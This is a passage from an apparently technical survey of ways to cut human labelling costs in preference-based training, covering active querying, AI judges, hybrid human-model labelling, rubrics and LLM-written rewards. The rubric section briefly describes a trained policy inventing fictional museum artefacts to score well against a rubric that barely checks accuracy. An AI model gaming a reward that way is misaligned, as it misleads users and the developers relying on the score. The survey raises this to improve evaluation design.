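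For the model Oh and colleagues examined most closely, the rule for choosing pairs had no statistically significant advantage over random selection, and each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took about 20 times as long. They suggest that a modern language model's outputs are already varied enough for random pairs to be informative.

The selection rule may also have contributed to the negative result. When the system correctly predicts a large difference within a pair, the label adds almost nothing because it only confirms the prediction. Asghari and colleagues did nearly the opposite, choosing pairs on which an ensemble disagreed. They also tried training without a reward model and could not make it competitive. The negative result therefore does not refute their method, but it shows that a plausible selection rule can use a lot of computing without saving any labels.

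Selection did make training steadier for one fragile model, Gemma-2B. With random pairs, its accuracy on standard tests fell by an average of 10 to 12 points under two of the judges, because some runs collapsed. With selected pairs, its accuracy hardly changed.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports modest gains from giving the policy a bonus for exploring pairs whose features past comparisons cover poorly. After three rounds, the win rate on general prompts was 92.8%, compared with 91.2% for the same training without a bonus. The gain was larger in programming, where the share of medium-difficulty problems solved rose from 14.5% to 18.8%. The labels came from a reward model or, for code, from running tests.

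Their results also support Li and Yan's warning about fixed opponents. The final win rate was 92.5% when both responses came from the current policy, and 91.7% when one came from the previous policy and the other from the starting policy.

### When each question takes minutes

Choosing questions well matters more when a person has to physically try something before answering. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) consider assistive robots such as exoskeletons. The user tries a new control setting for about two minutes and says whether it is better or worse than the last one. The software has to learn both how each setting affects that person's body and which effects the person cares about.

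The researchers simulated 30 users whose preferences depended on eight outcomes, and compared three ways of choosing the next setting. One is random choice, which ignores what the software has learned. Another is the mutual-information rule, which picks the setting whose comparison should reveal most about the user's preferences. This rule has to predict how an untried setting will affect the user, and if the prediction is wrong, the user answers a less useful question.

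The third rule, boundary lookahead, allows for this. For each candidate setting, it works out what the trial might show and how both parts of the model would change. It then picks the setting that should leave the least uncertainty about other comparisons that are still hard to predict. The table gives the number of comparisons needed before the learned reward mispredicted only 10% of a user's choices:

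| Rule for choosing the next setting | Comparisons needed | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 958 | 31.9 hours |
| Mutual information | 563 | 18.8 hours |
| Boundary lookahead | 413 | 13.8 hours |

Boundary lookahead saves each user 18.2 hours compared with random choice, but it still takes 13.8 hours, which is a long time to spend making an exoskeleton comfortable. Accepting lower precision would save most of that time. When the test left out pairs that the user would find nearly equal, about 50 comparisons, or 1.7 hours, were enough.

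How the rules ranked also depended on the task. The mutual-information rule needed more comparisons than choosing them at random when the number of outcomes was the largest tested. Leaving out an outcome that users cared about did far more damage than including irrelevant ones. A designer should therefore spend time on the list of outcomes before refining the selection rule.

### Asking about what people overlooked

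In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) start with a robot that a person has already taught by demonstration. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee may keep it upright and away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it passes to people. The demonstrations then misrepresent how much that distance matters. Standard active querying still treats them as evidence of how much it matters, so it uses up its first questions correcting the error.

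Merker and colleagues sort the task's features into three groups before asking the person any questions. The software keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about well-covered features, discards what it inferred from them about overlooked features, and assumes that irrelevant objects, such as an apple on the table, don't matter. They call this starting point an informed prior. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the overlooked features, so an ordinary rule for choosing informative questions now concentrates on them. The robot also tells the person which feature to focus on.

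In simulation, policies learned with the informed prior scored 13% higher than those learned with standard active querying after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in a task where the demonstrations had neglected two related features.

Twelve people then tested the method, answering ten questions per task about simulated clips of the robot arm. The informed prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly, and they worked better together than their separate effects would suggest. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and lowered the reported workload. But the study gave the software the true list of overlooked features. In practice, the software has to infer that list from demonstrations, and errors there reduce the gain. The study also told participants what the robot's goals were, so the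 score did not reflect their own wishes.

Explanations can also continue for too many questions. In simulations with one overlooked feature, the policy improved over the first few questions and then got worse. A person who attends only to the distance from people reveals nothing about how to balance it against the distance from the laptop. A designer should therefore drop the instruction after a few questions.

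### Reusing earlier tasks

A reward model that has learned other tasks may need only a few comparisons for a new one. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, pretrained a reward model on ten simulated robot-arm tasks so that it would adapt quickly to new ones. Whenever new comparisons arrived, the system went back to the pretrained weights and adapted them to all the comparisons collected so far.

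On most of six new tasks, this matched PEBBLE, an earlier method that uses no data from other tasks, with a twentieth of the comparisons. PEBBLE had used 25,000 comparisons to learn to open a drawer, and a twentieth of that is 1,250. People could supply that many, though it would still be tedious.

The pretraining needed far more labels than the new tasks did. The ten earlier tasks each had 25 variations, with 6,000 comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million in all. People didn't have to label these because a program computed the labels from rewards that the researchers already knew. A team without such rewards would have to reuse comparisons from earlier projects, and it would save labels only if it would have collected those comparisons anyway.

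Pretraining on earlier tasks can also make a new task harder to learn. In one experiment, the robot had to close a door. With PEBBLE, it could slam its arm into the door, but the pretrained reward encouraged it to grasp the handle first, which is harder to learn. Hejna and Sadigh expect training from scratch to work better for a task very unlike the earlier ones.

### Simulated raters and real ones

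Most of these reductions in questions come from simulations, and simulated raters differ from people in ways that favour the methods under test. The rater used by Asghari and colleagues chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, which their reward model also assumes. It is a single rater with fixed preferences, whereas a vendor's raters disagree with one another. It also both supplied the labels and scored the final policies, so a policy that learned its quirks would score well even if people disliked the results.

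In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) compared simulated labels with human ones. They trained an agent to move to different parts of a circular room. The rater looked at a picture of each path and either named the target area it reached or called the path irrelevant. The researchers gave 400 labels themselves, in 12 sessions of 90 seconds each, and 30% of their labels differed from the simulated rater's.

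Random variation on both sides explains some of this, but the researchers attribute more of it to a difference in standards. People often accepted paths that ended just outside a target area, which the simulated rater usually rejected. The agent is supposed to learn people's judgement, so those acceptances were not mistakes. The simulation had measured how many labels it takes to learn a slightly different rule from the one people applied.

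The agent still learned similar skills from both kinds of label, so 30% disagreement doesn't necessarily ruin the result. This was one simple task, though, and the raters had designed the method. Disagreement may do more harm when people compare a robot's movements. In Hejna and Sadigh's study, four people each gave 48 comparisons per policy to teach a simulated arm to reach a target. Performance fell once a person's answers matched the true reward less than 75% of the time.

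The pairs that active querying selects as most informative may be ones that people can't tell apart. Hejna and Sadigh also chose pairs by the disagreement of an ensemble. The two clips in a pair often looked identical to real people, because they differed only in small changes to the robot's joints. The researchers added a button for skipping a pair and mixed in more randomly chosen pairs.

This can quickly use up a saving, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a selection rule needs a tenth as many comparisons as random selection when raters are right 84% of the time, the accuracy estimated earlier for InstructGPT's training raters. If they are right only 70% of the time on the selected pairs, each answer carries about a third as much information, and the tenfold saving shrinks to about threefold. At 60%, each answer carries about a thirteenth as much, so random pairs would require fewer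 comparisons.

This may be less of a problem for text than for video, because a rater can distinguish "positive" from "Neutral" as easily as a program can. But none of these studies compared selected pairs with random ones using real raters. The 12 participants in Merker and colleagues' study tested the informed prior and the explanations, and every version they used chose its questions actively. The tenfold figure is therefore better treated as an upper limit than a forecast.

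### Matching the method to the job

The best choice depends mostly on how long a question takes to answer, how quickly answers come back, and what the team already knows about the reward.

| Setting | What to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with raters or users answering live | Pairs chosen by ensemble disagreement, with updates every few dozen answers | Raters and machines wait for each other |
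| Language model with weekly batches from a vendor | Random pairs from the latest policy, leaving out most pairs the reward model predicts confidently | The reward model may be confidently wrong |
| Physical device that each user has to try | Boundary lookahead | An important outcome missing from the list |
| Robot that someone has already taught by demonstration | Informed prior, with explanations for the first few questions | A wrong guess about what the person overlooked |
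| New task that resembles earlier ones | Reward model pretrained on those tasks | Habits from the old tasks that don't suit the new one |
| Many different behaviours to learn at once | Category labels instead of comparisons | Unclear boundaries between categories |

The last row follows from a calculation by Hussonnois and colleagues. If half of all clips show nothing useful and the rest are spread evenly over 16 behaviours, a category label gives information about one of those behaviours half the time. A comparison made to teach one behaviour is informative only if exactly one of the two clips shows it, which happens about 3% of the time by their formula.

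Whichever selection rule a team uses, it should still choose some pairs at random. Random pairs reveal errors that the reward model makes with high confidence. They also provide a fair test set, since accuracy on deliberately difficult pairs is a poor measure of accuracy in ordinary use. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which presents a system for actively collecting preference data, warns that such systems can amplify biases in the prompts, raters or judges.

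Before building anything elaborate, a team can check whether people can answer the selected questions. It could have two raters judge each of 200 selected pairs and 200 random ones. At three minutes per judgement and $40 an hour, plus the vendor's margin, the 800 judgements would cost about $2,400. If the raters agree on 73% of the random pairs but only 58% of the selected ones, their implied accuracy falls from 84% to 70%, and the team should expect about a third of the saving estimated in simulation.

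Measuring the saving is harder. In the summarisation data of Stiennon and colleagues, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by 1.1 points. A rule that halves the comparisons needed would give about the same gain with the number of comparisons held fixed. To detect 1.1 points reliably, a team might need 13,000 test pairs, costing about $48,000, although fewer would do if the two reward models being compared tend to fail on the same pairs. Halving an order of 20,000 comparisons would save only $36,000. For an order of that size, active querying makes sense only if the software already exists or the expected saving is much larger than twofold.

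## When a model can judge in place of a person

Active querying reduces the number of questions, but a person still has to answer each one. A language model can answer the same questions far more cheaply. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference costs at least $1, and sometimes more than $10 per prompt, while one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. At that price, a model could label the 20,000 comparisons in the earlier order for under $200, compared with about $72,000 for human labels.

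### From prompt to label

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes how to get a label from a model. The prompt contains instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, the two answers to compare, and an ending such as "Preferred Response=". The software takes the model's probabilities for "1" and "2" as the next word and rescales them to add up to one. The result is a soft label, such as 70% for one answer and 30% for the other.

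Models tend to favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the results. If the judge gives answer A 70% when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the label is 55%, and the reward model is trained to score the two answers almost equally. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before choosing brought its labels closer to people's on every task, while detailed instructions and worked examples helped only on some.

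Training then proceeds as in ordinary RLHF. In a variant without a reward model, the judge scores each new answer from 1 to 10 while the policy trains. This avoids stale comparisons, but the judge has to score every answer the policy generates. At a cent per score, a million answers would cost $10,000.

A company should read a model's licence before choosing it as a judge. *Dr. SoW* (2024) warns that the terms of proprietary models generally rule out this use in commercial products.

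### The first comparisons with human feedback

According to Lambert, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in 2022, was the earliest documented large-scale use of model-generated data in RLHF. People write a list of principles, called a constitution. A model answers a prompt, criticises its answer using one of the principles and revises it, and the developers train on the revised answers. A model also chooses between pairs of answers using the principles. Anthropic trained its reward model on a mixture of these AI preferences and human preferences, and Lee and colleagues point out that the work never compared the two directly.

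"RLAIF vs. RLHF" compared training on AI feedback with training on human feedback for summaries and chatbot replies. People preferred the policy trained on AI feedback to the starting model 71% of the time for summaries and 63% for helpful replies. The figures for human feedback were 73% and 64%, and the differences between the two kinds of feedback were not statistically significant. On prompts that invited harmful replies, 88% of the answers were harmless after AI feedback, 76% after human feedback and 64% from the starting model.

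The human labels came from existing public datasets, including Anthropic's, whose crowdworkers had agreed with the company's researchers only 63% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that a model can match ordinary crowdworkers on general tasks, which is a lower standard than matching specialists. Combining human and model labels did no better than using human labels alone, but the experiment covered only simple ways of combining them.

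### Practice in 2026

Models have since largely taken over writing example answers. For comparisons, Lambert reports that academic studies get similar results from AI and human labels, but that the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. He advises newcomers to try AI feedback first and expects larger projects to add human feedback later.

His rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. The difference matters when a team buys more labels. Suppose the shorter answer is better for one kind of question. If human raters choose it 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, about 700 of 1,000 judgements will favor it, and the reward model will learn to prefer it. An AI judge biased toward long answers might choose the shorter one only 40% of the time, and a million of its labels would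 train the reward model more firmly to prefer the longer one.

### Sending likely errors to people

If a model's errors cluster in certain pairs, a team can keep most of the cheap labels and pay people to correct the rest. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to find those pairs:

1. A general-purpose model, such as GPT-4o, labels every pair.
2. The developers fit a reward model to these labels.
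3. For each pair, they subtract the reward model's score for the rejected answer from its score for the chosen one. A large positive difference means that the reward model strongly agrees with the label, and a negative one means that it disagrees.
4. They sort the pairs by this difference and look for the points where the curve bends sharply. The upper bend marks the end of the labels they trust. If it lies at +3, they reverse every label below −3 without asking anyone.
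5. People label a batch of pairs, starting from that lower cutoff.
6. The developers train a new reward model on the trusted labels and the human ones, with each human label repeated four times by default so that the model labels don't drown it out. They leave out many of the doubtful pairs in between.
7. After several rounds, the final reward model labels the whole dataset.

The method works because a reward model cannot easily fit labels that contradict the general pattern. It runs on a random quarter of the data, which concentrates the human effort. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public chatbot data, human labels for 6% of the full dataset raised accuracy on new pairs from 74.7% to 89.6%. On summaries of Reddit posts, human labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. At $3.58 per label, labeling 6% of HH-RLHF's 161,000 pairs, or about 9,700, would cost about $35,000, compared with about $576,000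 for all of them.

The human labels and the repetition were both necessary. In a test that began with a weaker judge, five rounds of the full method raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0% to 87.7%. Accuracy reached only 75.7% without human labels, and 75.8% with human labels but no repetition or exclusion of doubtful pairs.

The researchers also trained policies on each set of labels and measured how often another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, preferred them to the starting policy:

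| Labels used in training | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| All human labels after correction | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The last row reveals a weakness in the experiment, which is that no raters took part. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels, reversed the 20% to 25% that it disagreed with, and treated the resulting labels as correct. Whenever RLTHF called for a human label, it received one of these. The test therefore assumed raters who made almost no errors and whose judgements a reward model could predict unusually well.

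Real raters make mistakes, so they would probably have to supply more labels. If they are right 84% of the time, as estimated earlier for InstructGPT's raters, one error-free answer is worth about 2.8 of theirs. The 6% and 7% would then rise to roughly 17% and 20%, so people would still be spared about four fifths of the work.

The method can also miss a consistent bias. If GPT-4o always favours longer answers, the reward model learns to do the same, and the resulting errors end up among the trusted labels. People check fewer than 0.1% of all pairs among those labels, which is enough to catch a general misreading of the task but not errors on one unusual kind of question.

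### Routing each item

Other methods choose the labeler separately for each item. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) chooses among a fast model, a slower model that reasons at length, and a person. It gives each item an uncertainty score between 0 and 1 and uses two thresholds to assign it. The fast model labels items that score below the lower threshold, the reasoning model labels those between the two, and people label the rest.

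To set the thresholds, the team collects human labels for a calibration sample and tries many pairs of thresholds on it. It rejects any pair whose error rate might exceed the target, using an upper bound that at 95% confidence is

measured error + 1.645 × standard deviation / √(sample size)

If the target error is 5% and the measured error is 3%, a sample of 100 fully labelled items gives an upper bound of 5.8%, so the thresholds fail. A sample of 1,000 gives an upper bound of 3.9%, so they pass. The team uses the cheapest pair of thresholds that passes.

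On a set of mathematics problems, this method cut the cost of labelling by 78.5% compared with having experts label everything, while keeping the error below 5%. The researchers estimated the expert's cost from the amount of text rather than from wages, so the percentage does not measure savings in wages. The guarantee covers only items like those in the calibration sample, and a policy that keeps changing soon produces different ones.

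Preferences are harder to handle because Zeng and colleagues treat the human label as correct. If raters are right 84% of the time, a 5% target would let even perfect models judge only about 31% of the items, because the raters' mistakes would count against the models. For comparisons, the target should allow for how often two people disagree.

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) set a target for agreement with people. A cheap model judges a pair of responses when it is confident and otherwise passes the pair to a stronger model. On a set of chatbot comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people, their method guaranteed more than 80% while deciding almost 80% of the pairs, leaving about a fifth that could go to human raters.

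All these methods depend on a good measure of uncertainty, and a model's stated confidence may not be one. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) asked people and a model which of two stories was more like a third, and how confident they were on a scale from 1 to 5. When the model answered 5 and the person was also confident, they agreed at least 94.6% of the time. When the model answered 4 and the person was confident, they agreed no more often than chance, so a team that treated 4 as "fairly sure" would have accepted useless labels.

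Longer reasoning does not always resolve uncertain cases. In *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), a system for labeling online shopping items sent 22% of the test items to people. On those items, a model that answered directly was right 39.7% of the time, and a reasoning model 33.8%. Both were right between 75% and 80% of the time on the other items. Even choosing the better model for each item would have reached only 79.1% accuracy overall, so doing better required people.

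### A dataset of 40 million pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* combines people and models on a much larger scale. It starts with 40 million comparisons from public sources and keeps 26 million after a two-stage check.

The first stage took eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. For each pair, a model wrote notes on the type of task, how controversial it was and what a good answer should contain. People corrected these notes and labelled a reference set, using search engines and AI tools but making the final decision themselves. The researchers then tested a reward model on the reference set to find its weak spots. For each pair the reward model got wrong, the software fetched eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For each pair the model got right with probability p, the software fetched 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so a correct prediction at 73% brought in three. Several language models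 labelled the new pairs after seeing similar examples that people had labelled.

The second stage involved no people. When the current reward model's preference matched a pair's existing label, the software accepted the pair without relabelling it. It sent the other pairs to the model judges. It also filtered the data with a reward model trained only on human-checked labels. The best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs has eight billion parameters and averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters.

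In an experiment on the first round, checking the pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. The raters' tools mattered just as much. Raters added 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, 1.1 when they also had the model's notes, and 3.2 when they had search engines and AI tools as well. A buyer who cuts the time per comparison may therefore lose most of the benefit of human labels.

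The 0.1-point gain seems to conflict with the success of AI feedback in 2023. A likely explanation is that the Skywork reward model had already been trained on 80,000 good pairs, so ordinary AI labels could improve it only slightly. The judges were also mostly models from 2024 and 2025, and a stronger judge might improve it more today.

The researchers also relabelled the reference set in several ways and measured agreement with the original labels:

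| Who supplied the labels | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, plus similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

The original labels came from people who worked with AI tools, which favours the last two rows, so the gap between models alone and people alone is more informative. That gap is six points on objective questions and 13 on subjective ones, where search engines help little.

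### From judging answers to writing the test

A person can also write down how to judge an answer and leave the judging to software. The cheapest way is an automatic check, such as comparing a mathematical answer with the known result or running a program against tests. In an example from Lambert, a model writes one poem about a goldfish with the instruction to start every sentence with the letter g, and another without that instruction. The first becomes the preferred answer without anyone having to compare the two, but this doesn't test whether the poem is good.

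Rubrics extend this approach to answers with no single correct form. A language model grades each answer against a list of criteria, and their weights turn the grades into a reward. In one scheme that Lambert reproduces, a rubric for a science question has 7 to 20 criteria. Desirable features get weights from 1 to 5, and common mistakes get −1 or −2. One simple formula for the reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria that apply / total of the positive weights

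If the positive weights are 5, 3 and 1, an answer that earns the 5 and the 3 but makes a mistake worth −2 scores (5 + 3 − 2) / 9, or 0.67.

The main saving comes from reusing the rubric. Mercor's workers took several hours to write a question, an ideal answer and a detailed rubric. At three hours and $120 an hour, with the vendor's margin from earlier, that costs about $540, as much as 50 comparisons by the same expert. But the rubric still applies as the policy changes, while comparisons become less useful. If training samples 16 answers to the question on each of ten passes, it uses the rubric 160 times, at $3.36 per use plus the cost of grading. If a model drafts the rubric and the expert spends 15 minutes correcting it, the cost falls to about $45, or 28 cents per use before grading.

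Errors in a rubric are reused too. Another rubric in the same chapter is for a request to suggest five obscure ancient artefacts for a museum exhibition about mysteries. Its ten criteria include having five artefacts from different cultures, an account of each one's mysterious origins, a sense of intrigue and engaging language. Only one mentions accuracy, alongside clarity and good organisation. A policy could invent five fascinating objects and still satisfy the other nine. A careless rater's comparison affects only one pair, whereas this weakness would affect every answer to the prompt, and training would push the policy towards whatever the rubric doesn't penalise. An expert reviewing a rubric should therefore try to write a bad answer that gets full marks.

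*Skywork-Reward-V2* collects benchmark results that allow a rough comparison between rubrics and preferences. LMUnit, a judge that tests answers against written criteria, scored 80.5 on RewardBench 2 when built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Two reward models built on the same base and trained on preferences scored 76.0 and 76.5. But Skywork's much smaller reward model, trained on carefully checked preferences, scored 84.1. It also scored 66.2 to LMUnit's 48.8 on recognising whether an answer follows precise instructions, a task for which written criteria might seem ideal. The models had different training data, so careful checking of that data may matter more than the choice between rubrics and preferences.

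The benchmark measures whether a judge picks the better answer, which is only indirect evidence of how good a policy trained with that judge would be. Lambert considers it established that training with rubrics improves scientific reasoning and factual accuracy. A team choosing between the two could try both on a few hundred prompts, spending the same amount on each, and have people compare the resulting policies.

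### Where model judges fail

A model has trouble judging answers that depend on specialist facts it can't look up. A company's internal rules are not on the public internet, and Xu and colleagues note that privacy restrictions may allow only the customer's own experts to see the data. Some research is also so new that no reference answer exists. When the facts are public, a model with a search engine can be more reliable than a general rater. The Skywork researchers also found that models were better than their annotators at checking mathematics and code.

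With contested values, a model can predict the usual answer and still misrepresent the people who would give a different one. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, measure this for simulated users, each with a written profile. A small model predicts what each user would prefer, and three larger models provide a second opinion. If the small model gives answer A a probability p and the larger ones average q, the expected squared error of its label is

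q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

When p is 80%, the error is 0.16 if the larger models also average 80% and 0.46 if they average 30%. The method collects human labels where this error is large, and gives extra weight to users whose preferences the model predicts badly and to any group the designer wants to prioritise. In one setting, a question about a user with an accuracy score of 0.7 gets 2.5 times the weight of an equally uncertain question about a user with a score of 0.9.

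With true labels for 20% of the comparisons, the trained policies closed 75% to 86% of the gap in preference prediction between using only AI labels and using only true labels. The "true" preferences were synthetic, so the result shows that the allocation works when the profiles describe people well. If all four models are wrong about a group in the same way, the estimated error is small, so nobody asks the group's members.

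A model can misjudge cases that depend on context even when it has the relevant facts. *BenchPreS* (2026) tests whether an assistant ignores a user's remembered preferences when they don't suit the situation, such as a liking for unusual formatting when the user is writing a formal message. The researchers first tried labelling the cases with language models, but the judgements were inconsistent, so they used people instead.

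Some outcomes don't appear in the text a model judges. The model can assess whether travel advice sounds sensible, but only the traveller finds out whether the connection was too tight. In the same way, one reward model strongly favoured Meta's twelfth chat character, but people then used it less. Models that judge driving or robot behaviour from video have a similar limit when the video doesn't show what matters.

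The hardest failures to detect are biases that the judge shares with the policy. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists three biases of model judges: favoring answers because of their position, favoring longer answers and favoring their own writing. It also cites a 2026 study of rubric-based judges that found no single set of countermeasures suited every judge. If the same model labels the training data and grades the finished policy, its preference for its own style raises the score twice. Xu and colleagues graded their policies with a Claude model because GPT models had supplied the labels. This keeps GPT's preference for its own writing out of the grading, but not any preference for long answers that both companies' models share.

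### Human raters fail at some of these too

Defenders of AI feedback can reply that many of these faults came from people. Lambert lists several biases in human preference data, including a preference for long answers, certain formatting and answers that flatter the user. A general rater knows no more about an unpublished experiment than a model does. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) adds that buyers can't observe how much effort a rater makes and often have no true label to check the work against. Some raters also ask chatbots for the answer, so buyers end up paying human rates for AI feedback.

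The evidence supports this argument where there is a right answer. AI feedback led to more harmless replies than crowdworkers' labels did, and reversing a quarter of the human labels in HH-RLHF improved the policy. The argument is weaker for matters of taste. When a user prefers blunt criticism to encouragement, the designer wants to learn that preference, and a model's answer is only a guess about it, even if it is more consistent. The argument also doesn't help with outcomes that only the user experiences, although it is a good reason to ask actual users rather than hired raters.

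### Dividing a fixed human budget

The best use of a human label is where it corrects the most, for the money, of what the model would have got wrong. For each kind of comparison, a team can calculate

priority = value of a correct label × (judge's error rate − person's error rate) / price of a human judgement

The error rates have to come from an audit. Two people each label a random sample of pairs, and so does the judge. The agreement between the two people gives a rater's accuracy h, by the formula used earlier. If the judge agrees with a single rater a share a of the time, and mistakes are independent, the judge's accuracy is

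(a + h − 1) / (2h − 1)

When h, the raters' accuracy, is 84% and the judge agrees with raters 70% of the time, the judge is right about 79% of the time. If it agrees with them 78% of the time, it is right about 91% of the time and makes fewer mistakes than they do. But the formula counts biases the judge shares with the raters as accuracy, so part of the audit should go to raters with more time and better tools and include pairs in which the longer answer is worse.

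Suppose a team has $72,000 and three kinds of comparison. Without repeated judgements, the earlier prices come to about $3 for a general rater and $30 for an attorney. The error rates for matters of taste below come from the Skywork table, and the others are assumptions:

| Kind of comparison | Judge wrong | Person wrong | Price per judgement | Net corrections per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 15% | 16% | $3 | None |
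| Matters of taste | 37% | 24% | $3 | 43 |
| Points of law | 30% | 5% | $30 | 8 |

An audit of 500 general pairs, 500 matters of taste and 100 points of law, with two people labelling each, costs about $12,000. None of the remaining $60,000 should go to general questions, because human labels there would be slightly worse than the model's free ones. The money should go to matters of taste first, unless a correct label on a point of law is worth more than about five times as much as one on a matter of taste. If there are 12,000 comparisons of taste to label, labelling them all costs $36,000 and produces about 1,560 net corrections. The last $24,000 buys 800 judgements from attorneys, which produce about 200 more net corrections.

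If there isn't enough money for people to judge every pair of a given kind, they should start with the pairs on which the model judge is least certain, except those that people can't choose between either. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) derives a rule for ranking models that favours pairs on which people disagree. That makes sense for measuring how opinion divides, but less so for training a reward model.

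The team should repeat the audit on a smaller scale after each round. Training rewards the policy for whatever the judge overrates, so the judge will tend to make more mistakes on the new outputs than on the old ones.

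## Human review when a language model writes the reward

A designer can also let a language model write the reward as code and ask people only to review the trained policies. The amount of human review in such a search can range from none to four short comments to more than a thousand comparisons. Each candidate reward needs its own training run, so computing is often the larger expense. The value of human review therefore depends mainly on whether a few hours of it make that computing more productive.

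### Where a person enters the search

Eureka, the 2023 system on which many later ones build, needs no human input while it searches for a reward. The language model writes candidate rewards from the task description and the simulator's source code, and the system compares them using a benchmark score instead of a human judge. After each round, the system keeps only the best reward and shows the language model how the value of each component of that reward changed during training.

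*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one such round for a simulated robot arm that has to press a button. The policies trained on the eight reward functions had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%. Eureka revised the best reward function and discarded the other seven.

Text2Reward has a language model write a reward function from an instruction and a simplified description of the environment. It writes only one per round, so no ranking is needed. In the interactive version, a person watches videos of the trained policy and types what is wrong with it, and the language model rewrites the reward using these comments instead of a benchmark score.

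REvolve's raters both rank policies, by comparing videos, and criticise them, by ticking boxes. Hazra and colleagues argue that Eureka wastes work by throwing away all but one reward function, so REvolve keeps a population of them, divided into 13 groups called islands:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, and people rate the policies trained on them.
2. To create a new reward function, the software picks an island and then one or two parents from it, favouring high Elo ratings both times. GPT-4 revises the single parent or combines the two.
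3. The new reward function joins its island only if its policy's rating is at least the island's average.
4. From time to time, reward functions move between islands, which keeps the population varied.

Every policy starts with an Elo rating of 1,500. When policy A meets policy B,

expected result for A = 1 / [1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400)]

change in A's rating = 32 × (actual result − expected result)

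A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If two policies have equal ratings, the winner gains 16 points. A policy rated 1,600 gains 11.5 points for beating one rated 1,500 but drops 20.5 if it loses. People also compare policies from different rounds, so earlier comparisons still count towards the ratings. If people scored each policy on a scale instead, they would have to rescore old policies as their standards rose.

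### What REvolve's raters added

Ten raters each judged 20 pairs of videos in each of seven rounds, for a total of 1,400 comparisons. Watching both videos in every pair, one after the other, takes 23 to 31 hours at 30 to 40 seconds per video. At $40 an hour plus the vendor's margin from the earlier labour budget, that would cost $1,400 to $1,900.

Hazra and colleagues tested REvolve on driving a car, making a humanoid robot run and opening a door with a robot hand, all in simulation. They ran REvolve and Eureka both with human feedback and with automatic feedback, which combined a handwritten fitness score with statistics from training. New raters then compared the best policy from each version:

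| Search and feedback | Driving | Running | Opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| REvolve, human | 1,575 | 1,586 | 1,594 |
| REvolve, automatic | 1,529 | 1,514 | 1,524 |
| Eureka, human | 1,499 | 1,557 | 1,522 |
| Eureka, automatic | 1,411 | 1,434 | 1,443 |
| Reward written by experts | 1,397 | 1,407 | 1,415 |

According to the Elo formula, REvolve with human feedback should beat its automatic version in 57% of driving comparisons and 60% of the others. Human feedback helped Eureka more, with expected win rates of 61% to 67%. It therefore seems to have added less to the better search method. These figures are rough because the researchers ran each search with only two random seeds. Elo ratings also stay close to their starting value when there are few comparisons, which would hide part of the difference.

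The versions with human feedback also did better on the handwritten fitness score, even though the automatic versions used that score to choose between candidates. This is probably because the score contained little information that GPT-4 could use to revise the code. For the running robot, the score was its average speed if it stayed up for all 1,000 steps and zero otherwise. A robot that fell at step 900 therefore scored the same as one that fell immediately, and the score didn't show why either fell.

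Improvement levelled off by the fifth round. Stopping there would have saved 400 comparisons and two sevenths of the computing.

The finished reward can also be useful in other environments. Hazra and colleagues used the driving rewards, without new feedback, to train policies in two unfamiliar simulations. In one with marked lanes, REvolve's policy lasted an average of 1,146 steps out of 1,500, compared with 759 for Eureka's and 710 for the experts'. In the other, which had heavier traffic, REvolve's policy lasted only 135 steps out of 1,000, compared with 99 and 71 for the other two policies and all 1,000 for a human driver.

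Hazra and colleagues also claim that RLHF would need far more data than REvolve's 1,400 comparisons. They did not train a reward model to test this, but argue by analogy with a common video classifier that learned from 650,000 clips, since a reward model for driving would also have to judge video. Christiano and colleagues needed only 700 comparisons for each simulated robot and 5,500 for each Atari game, where the reward model worked from screen images. At three to five seconds per comparison, even 5,500 would take less than eight hours, about a third of the time REvolve's raters needed. Street scenes are harder to learn from than Atari screens, so REvolve may still need fewer comparisons than RLHF for driving, but nobody has measured how many fewer.

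### Racing with and without a person's comments

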